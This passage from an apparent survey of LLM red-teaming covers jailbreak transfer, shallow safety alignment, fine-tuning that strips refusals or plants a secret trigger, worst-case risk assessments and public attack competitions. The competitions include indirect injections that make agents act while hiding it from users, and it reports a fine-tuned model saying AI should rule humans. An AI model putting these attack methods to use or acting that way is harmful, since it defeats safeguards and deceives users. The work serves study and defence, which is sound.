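The experiment is good evidence that a replica can be a better practice target than the model it started from, but weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes a student's style and knowledge. During training, attack transfer did not closely follow the similarity score, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. A useful control would be to train another student on a third model's answers and see whether transfer to the target increases as much. The experiment covers only three pairs of models, with one round of training each and no commercial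 targets.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, clarify what models need to share for an attack to transfer. They consider two networks that give the same output for every input but use different internal coordinates. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly. An attack that changes the internal numbers directly usually doesn't, because the same change points in a different direction in the second network. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the typical share of the effect that carries over is about 1/√H. With 4,096 dimensions this share is under 2%, and the effect is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it.

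In their experiments, attacks on language models' internal inputs mostly failed to transfer. Text suffixes for models that also accept images had success rates from 0% to 100% on new models. These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, whose similarity score compares neighbours and so doesn't change when the coordinates rotate. The results give a red team a reason to search for attacks in the text itself, even when the team can change the copy's internal numbers.

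A later version of the paper by Angell and colleagues, titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. The researchers think that natural language uses representations many models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Cipher jailbreaks may also transfer less often because a model has to be able to read the cipher before it can follow the request.

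In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) studied individual prompts and suffixes using the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Transfer success correlated with how strongly the request without the suffix activated this direction, how far the suffix pushed the model away from it, and how much the suffix changed other internal activity. Similarity in meaning between requests correlated only weakly with transfer.

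Companies that adapt a public model have a more immediate problem, because attackers already have the model their product was built from. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal activity of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on versions of it that had been trained further. The predictions were right at least about 75% of the time, even for a version the predictor had not seen.

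### Transfer to newer models

Recent experiments on commercial models have produced very different results. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tuned an attack image on an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of requests without the attack and 26% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. Without the measurement taken before the attack, the 20% rate would have looked like partial transfer. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the large difference in size between the models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it may instead be because an image affects a vision-language model more like a change to its internal numbers than like a change to its text.

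Text attacks have done better. *JailBound* (2026) tuned prompts on Qwen 2.5 14B and reports an average success rate of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much higher rates on several open models. It suggests that the commercial service's filters, model size and differences in safety training may explain the gap.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found much stronger transfer than *JailBound* with attacks that place a harmful request after an invented conversation. Its program developed these conversations on one open model, then sent 40 attacks unchanged to commercial models. On the OpenAI and Google models, 76.7% of attempts produced harmful content, and 22.5% produced content with the highest harm score. The two papers used different targets, judges and requests, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the style of attack.

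An attacker can also transfer knowledge of which methods work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tries known jailbreaks on a stand-in and uses the results to choose among them on the target. With Gemma 3 4B as the stand-in, this succeeded on about 82% of requests to Gemma 3 27B. With Llama 3.3 70B, which is from another model family, it succeeded on 88%. These rates may be high partly because known jailbreaks easily break Gemma 3 27B, whichever stand-in the attacker uses.

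### Testing the original

A red team that finds an attack on a copy has to confirm it on the original before reporting a flaw there. It should send the attack several times, because answers vary, and also send the request without the attack, to see whether the original would have answered anyway. Someone should also check that the answers are actually harmful. The test should use the finished product with its filters on.

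The original may still be vulnerable even if no attack transfers. If a team tries 60 attacks from a copy and all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the transfer rate, but only for attacks from the same copy and the same search method.

The choice of replicas can greatly change the result. Suffixes found using only Vicuna had a 2.6% success rate on Claude 1, and adding Guanaco to the search raised it to 37.6%. Small changes to a failed attack can also help. A researcher on Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

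The same caution applies to benchmarks built from transferred attacks. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues run existing attack methods on a small set of development models and select the most effective prompts as a safety benchmark. Developers can easily update this benchmark.

An authorised team can learn more from a failed transfer than an outsider can, because it can turn off the filters and resend the attack to find out whether the model or a filter stopped it. If the model refuses, the team can use the failed attack as a starting point for a search on the original.

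## Alignment gaps and worst-case assessments

When the same jailbreak works on models from several developers, the weakness probably comes from something their training has in common. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two such causes of alignment gaps, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still start from them.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests. For example, an attacker can add harmless-looking style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. Training in following instructions then makes the model more likely to answer. Once it has begun an answer, pre-training makes it more likely to continue, because ordinary text seldom reverses itself abruptly.

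"Mismatched generalisation" describes safety training that covers fewer kinds of input than pre-training did. For instance, a model that has learned to read an unusual encoding may answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried about 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming, and labelled the answers by hand. For some attacks they also tested a control version without the feature thought to make the attack work. On GPT-4, rules that excluded normal refusals worked for 8 of the 32 requests, while the reversed rules worked for none, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Dictating a compliant opening worked for 7 requests, compared with 2 for a neutral opening, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

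Combining simple attacks was much more effective. The best combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so these rates measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

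Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request in the same form. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. The reward used to train InstructGPT penalised moving too far from the base model, so the objective itself included a trade-off between safety and pre-training. Size may even make mismatched generalisation worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand most encoded requests, whereas GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter might not be able to read what the model can. Ball and colleagues later proved a version of this claim with time-lock puzzles.

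Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation remain hypotheses about why safety training fails. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents combined attacks as evidence for mismatched generalisation, on the theory that a model may resist each technique separately but not an unfamiliar mixture. This is plausible, but a mixture can also increase the conflict between a model's objectives. The strongest combinations in *Jailbroken* drew on both causes, so their success can't show which one mattered more.

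### Refusals that depend on the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The evidence comes from two families of open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such an opening, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

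The researchers then compared the probabilities that the base and safety-trained models gave to each successive token of a harmful answer. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. A simple formula shows why this is a problem. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token).

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The harmful answer now has a probability of 0.00008, which looks safe. But if an attacker can get the model past the first token, the probability rises to 0.8. Zou and colleagues found suffixes that do this by making the model start its answer with agreement.

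Ordinary safety training gives the model little reason to learn to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins with dangerous instructions and then stops. During reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the later harmful words, so the reward model has nothing to penalise.

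Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The share of harmful answers under attack changed as follows:

| Attack | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
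| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's usefulness hardly changed. The first two rows are the least surprising, because the new examples closely resembled the attacks they cover. The last two are better evidence that depth matters, since the training contained nothing like those attacks. But the suffix attack still worked on almost a fifth of the requests, so shallowness can't be the whole explanation.

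Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis and found several ways to change the pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in stages suppressed unsafe answers far beyond their opening words. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with the standard method. The improvement held across three models, though the test answers came from the same source as the training data.

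*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models carry more information about harm than their replies suggest. As a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal activity distinguishes it more clearly from a harmless one. Partway through the reply, the researchers inserted the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The difference showed up mainly at these markers and much less at ordinary words. A developer could use this signal to stop a harmful reply after it has begun.

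*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning by switching off the neurons most important for reasoning in two models with 7 billion parameters. Their reasoning got worse, but their internal handling of harmful requests stayed much the same. The paper concludes that safety training had taught them a shortcut. Both are older chat models, so the result may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

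*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this and does not measure the leading models itself. Its own design makes the model assess the request before committing to an answer. The effect of safety training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. After the decision, the trained and untrained versions become similar again, so an attacker who could corrupt the decision might still meet little resistance afterwards.

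### Single messages and conversations

Wei and colleagues tested single messages and left conversations as an open question. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), by two researchers at the network and security company Cisco, compared the two on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into parts, adopt a persona or escalate gradually.

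Success rates per attack ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. Some of the results were:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
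| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 ranks far ahead of Nova 2 Lite on single-turn rates but behind it on multi-turn rates. For 8 of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, which suggests that reasoning can improve refusals in newer models, although the evidence comes from only one model.

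The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the two tests also used different attack techniques. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, which would be odd if the extra turns were the only difference. Role play was the most successful multi-turn strategy overall, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20.0%, but for every strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart.

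Small differences between models mean little here. Each model was tested in about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if all the attacks were independent, which gives a margin of about 4 points for GPT-5.4. If attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as large as 9 points. Even a 9-point margin is far too small to explain the jump for Gemini 3 Pro.

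The percentages don't estimate how often these models fail in normal use, because Cisco's team chose many of the prompts for their difficulty and tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. Conley and Chang also relied on success labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process and did not recheck them.

According to the security publication SC Media, Cisco concluded from the study that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring. Cisco has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells automated red teaming and a product that screens prompts and responses while an application runs. The advice may be good, but the experiment didn't include guardrails, so it can't show how well they work, whether they come from Cisco or from the model's developer.

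Open-weight models have the same weakness. The news site DIGIT reports that in Cisco's earlier test of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, with the highest success rate, 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

### How further training erodes refusals

A model that resists attacks when its developer releases it may stop doing so after someone trains it further. A study that Qi led in 2023 found that a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues measured the effect again on two open models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered after training on different data:

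| Further training | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Training on harmful examples had a similar effect on both models, but harmless training did serious damage only to Llama 2, and only on two of the three tasks. A company that adapts a model therefore has to test whether the model's refusals survived, rather than assume that they did or didn't.

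The damage began in the first few tokens, as the shallow account predicts. When the researchers limited how much further training could change the first five tokens, the rate after training on harmful examples fell to 4.6% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Gemma. The models still learned the harmless tasks about as well, except that Llama 2 gained less in mathematics. A provider that lets customers train models on its own servers could impose this limit. It offers no protection against an attacker who has the weights and can train the model without it.

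An attacker can also make the damage hard to notice. In another test, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to answer harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. It answered 90.9% of requests with the trigger and 7.6% without it. A red team that didn't know the trigger would see a model that still refused most harmful requests.

Training can change more than what a model refuses. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should rule over humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the code's apparent purpose mattered too. The altered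 GPT-4o still refused most harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the problem.

Researchers at Microsoft cut the data needed to remove a model's refusals down to one prompt. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also trains many automated attackers, but rewarded the model for complying with a harmful request. The prompt asked for misinformation and mentioned neither violence nor crime. Microsoft (2026) reports that this was enough to reliably remove the safety training of all 15 models tested, which had between 7 and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became more willing to help in every harm category of the SORRY-Bench benchmark, although the training prompt belonged to only one.

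The attack requires control over the model's training, so sending the same prompt to a chatbot would not have this effect. Russinovich and colleagues found that the altered models remained largely as useful, and that the method removed refusals more thoroughly on average than earlier methods. The effect spread from one topic to all the others, which suggests that refusals on different topics share a mechanism. Shallow alignment could explain this, since most refusals begin with the same few words, but the Microsoft experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

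Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that no test based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify its behaviour after further training. A model can behave well now but have weights that would make it misbehave after an ordinary update. In their experiments, larger models could contain more of this hidden misalignment. They recommend examining the weights or the update method, or retesting the model after the update. Retesting is the most practical option for a company without specialist researchers.

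### How to build a worst-case assessment

If attackers can remove refusals, a developer also needs to know what a model could do without them. A worst-case assessment estimates this in three steps:

1. The team removes the safeguards or assumes that they will fail. It may train the refusals away or use an internal version that never had them.
2. It tries to get the strongest possible performance on the dangerous task, with extra training, suitable tools and repeated attempts.
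3. It compares the result with a danger threshold, with human experts and with models that attackers can already use.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released its weights. Their threat model was an attacker with technical expertise, good data and several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

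The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained two specialised versions, one to research biological questions with a web browser and the other to solve hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

The biology results show why testing only the released model is not enough. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser.

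Extra training helped much less with hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The model often failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In simulated networks, which are closer to real operations than puzzles are, every model tested scored 0% unless it got hints, so those scores are little help in judging which model is more dangerous.

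The main comparison was with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse at hacking. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 in biology and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do with open models, and released it.

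Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model, gpt-oss, so their comparison underestimated the worst case for other open models and probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss would add. Overestimating that risk is safer than underestimating it when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

Other weaknesses in the study could make the model look less dangerous than it is. The researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. An attacker could address all of these weaknesses, and the weights will still be available when better methods appear.

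Small differences from existing models can also add up over time. If each new open model scores only 3 points higher than the best one already available, every release looks like a minor step, but after ten of them attackers have a model that scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend judging a model's absolute level as well. A developer who repeats the test also can't simply use the latest closed model as the baseline. A result just below o3 was reassuring in August 2025 because of where o3 stood relative to the threshold, not because it was one of OpenAI's best models.

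### Grading a finding

A worst-case assessment helps a team judge how serious a successful attack is, but the urgency of a fix depends on more than the harm. Five features are useful for grading a finding:

- Severity is the harm that the attacker could do with the result, beyond what is possible with existing tools.
- Reliability is how often the attack works under a stated judge and number of attempts.
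- Breadth is how many kinds of request, models or products it affects. A universal jailbreak is broad within its domain.
- Cost to the attacker includes money, queries, skill and access, as well as the expert time needed to find the attack.
- Persistence is how much of the weakness remains after the developer tries to fix it. The jailbreak template that worked on ChatGPT again once Yu and colleagues had added some text is an example of a fix that failed.

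An unreliable attack can still be serious if each attempt takes few resources and nobody notices the failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the hacking results that their model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on his own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably could not.

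Microsoft's single-prompt finding might receive these grades:

| Feature | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate | The models lose their refusals but gain no new knowledge, and all are fairly small |
| Reliability | High | The method worked on all 15 models |
| Breadth | High | It affected several model families and spread across categories of harm |
| Cost | Low with the weights | One prompt is enough, but the attacker must be able to run reinforcement learning |
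| Persistence | High for open models | The developer can't recall or update copies that people have already downloaded |

The severity grade is the least certain because it depends on what each model can do once it complies, which a benchmark of refusals doesn't measure. The attack also adds less to the overall danger than the other grades suggest because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, people had already published non-refusing versions of many open models.

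A company that adapts an open model should treat the finding as urgent and test the model's refusals after every round of training, as Microsoft recommends. For a closed model that customers can't train, the cost row would be completely different, because an attacker would first have to steal the weights.

### Do worst-case tests overstate the risk?

One objection to worst-case assessments is that few real attackers resemble the imagined one. OpenAI's test assumed a budget of millions of dollars and used the company's own best training methods. Most of the biology tests were also harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, and answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. The test also leaves out the filters, monitoring and account bans that someone misusing a commercial product could face.

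This objection is right that a high score isn't a forecast of attacks. The expected harm from a model depends on how many people try to misuse it, how much the model helps them and how often they then succeed in the real world. A worst-case assessment estimates only how much the model helps, and only for an unusually capable attacker. A high score is still a reason to investigate further and strengthen the safeguards.

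A worst-case test is most informative when the score is low. If a well-funded team with the best methods can't make a model dangerous, an amateur with the same model is unlikely to manage it. A low score from a weak test would be much less reassuring, because the testers might not have tried hard enough. This reasoning works only if the simulated attacker is stronger than the real ones, and the small datasets and simple tools in OpenAI's test leave some doubt about that.

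It is plausible to assume that an open-weight model's safeguards will be removed, given how little data the Microsoft researchers needed to do so. The assumption is weaker for closed models, since their developers can keep filters in place, watch for misuse and change the model later, so it makes sense to test those models both with and without their safeguards. The difference between the results shows how much the developer is relying on the safeguards, and therefore how hard a red team should try to break them.

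## What human red teams and public competitions found

Developers have usually asked people to try to break their safeguards. At first they hired crowdworkers, later they held prize competitions open to anyone, and recently some have given a few experts hours or days with a single product.

### Crowdworkers against Anthropic's early models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. Each worker chatted with an assistant and tried to get it to say something offensive or harmful. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

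The assistant ran on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four versions:

- The plain version was a base model with one example conversation in its prompt.
- The prompted version had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- The rejection sampling version wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful.
- The last version had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the same scoring model supplying the reward.

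The 14 examples made little difference. Rejection sampling resisted attacks best, though often by giving evasive answers. The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no trend with size.

That last finding is weaker than it seems because it relies on harm scores from the scoring model, the same model used to train the assistant through reinforcement learning. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Larger models may have become better at getting good scores from the scoring model without becoming equally hard for people to attack.

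The workers' ratings weren't very reliable. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, with the ratings simplified to success or failure. Agreement among the reviewers and the original workers was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The attacks also varied less than one would expect from their number. About 50 workers made about 80% of them. Anthropic paid per task, so some workers reused a template, such as asking for insults that start with different letters. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's staff found successful role-play attacks that appeared nowhere in the dataset.

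### Three competitions

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition with ten challenges in direct prompt injection. Each challenge gave a model an ordinary task, such as translation, and competitors had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. They solved nine challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

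In the practice area, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the prompts that competitors submitted for scoring. The models were the same, but people mostly submitted prompts that had already worked. A competition's success rate therefore depends heavily on which attempts the organisers count.

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a larger competition in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated workplaces in which competitors tried to make agents break their own rules. In one, the competitor had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun, although the assistant had information that its user was 14. An automated judge scored each attack, and human experts reviewed appeals.

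Every model failed on every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. In each category that included both kinds of attack, planted text succeeded three to nine times as often, so differences between the scenarios don't explain the whole gap.

Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect injections and added the condition that the agent had to carry out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, an assistant reads a marketing email containing instructions to mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes 41 such scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen.

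| | HackAPrompt | Agent competition | Indirect injection arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over 2,800 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 600,000 | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 78,000 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Prizes | $37,500 | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the arena, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. The difference was much smaller when counted by scenario, as competitors broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13.

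More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a science exam correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and with only 13 models the correlation could be due to chance. Each developer's training seems to matter more. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies' models were among the targets, but favouritism is less of a concern because Gray Swan hid the models' names from competitors. A bigger limitation is that most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, so the ranking may differ for products that use it.

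### How far the attacks carried over

After the arena closed, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable target, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. The researchers suggest that beating a well-defended model requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The earlier agent competition showed the same pattern of transfer.

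Part of this result may reflect the order in which competitors attacked the models. They could develop an attack on an easy model and then try it on a hard one, so some of the attacks that broke Opus may already have been general before they were tried on it. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks. Under either explanation, the attacks that beat the most robust model available are the best ones for a red team to try elsewhere.

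The most broadly effective attack in the arena was a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person contributed all 63 versions in the collection.

### Expert tests of layered safeguards

Competitions mostly test models without their developers' separate filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two such filters, which Anthropic built by retraining Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it is written and can stop it at any token. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

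The company invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a platform that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking it, and almost certainly more than 3,000. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to that model's.

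When Anthropic investigated one report that had seemed to succeed, it found that its software was passing on up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this error.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without filters. The long human exercise, however, tested the prototype and not this version. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They again recruited people through HackerOne to test it, and UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of it.

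UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one in every system they have tested, according to UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For one leading system, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on biological questions. For another, released six months later, they needed a new attack and over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

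This progress is real but uneven. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies said that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few dangerous subjects. UK AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems from other providers.

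Newer estimates are consistent with these findings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold across the models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

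Another result on GPT-5.6 seems to conflict with that one. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card from the same month, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Both results can be right, because UK AISI's testers had extensive "grey-box" access (more information about the system than a customer gets) and attacked versions that OpenAI could still repair.

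### Difficulty and frequency

A successful exercise proves that a failure exists and gives a rough idea of the skill and time needed to find it. Each of UK AISI's two published times comes from one evaluation of one system. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, a first success after seven hours would be compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours, at 95% confidence. Experts don't search at random, so the real uncertainty may be smaller, but a fortyfold difference between two single tests is still only approximate.

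A jailbreak can take far longer to find than to use. UK AISI expects a novice would need far more than seven hours to develop such an attack. If the expert posted the attack online, the novice might need only minutes to use it, as with the publicly known attack in the first test. How quickly a developer notices and fixes a jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long it took to find.

A failed search also leaves some room for doubt. Even if all 405 people invited to Anthropic's bounty had taken part and failed independently, the 3/n rule would still allow up to about 0.7% of similar people, or seven in 1,000, to succeed with the same effort.

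None of these exercises measures how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Competitors in the arena saw the entire conversation before writing their injection, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not an estimate of real-world frequency. Even that is slightly too strong, because the average includes many attempts by inexperienced people, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

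A competition can help estimate how often an agent obeys the injections it reads, but not how often it encounters them in use. An agent that reads 1,000 documents a day and obeys 0.5% of the injections in them will be hijacked about once every 20 days on average if one document in 100 contains an injection, and about once every 55 years if one in 100,000 does.

### How instructions steer the search

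Crowdworkers who get a list of topics tend to stay near it. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to leave room for creativity, but suspected they might have seen attacks on code if their instructions had mentioned it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods and found that testers' instructions varied hugely, from a single line to more than five hundred words.

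The researchers then tested whether the wording of the instructions matters. They took instructions from five real human exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For example, the vaguest version for physical harm named only the category, and the most detailed asked for directions for making a particular poison. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them against five open models. After the researchers dropped the failed runs, another model judged the remaining 20,812 answers.

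| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

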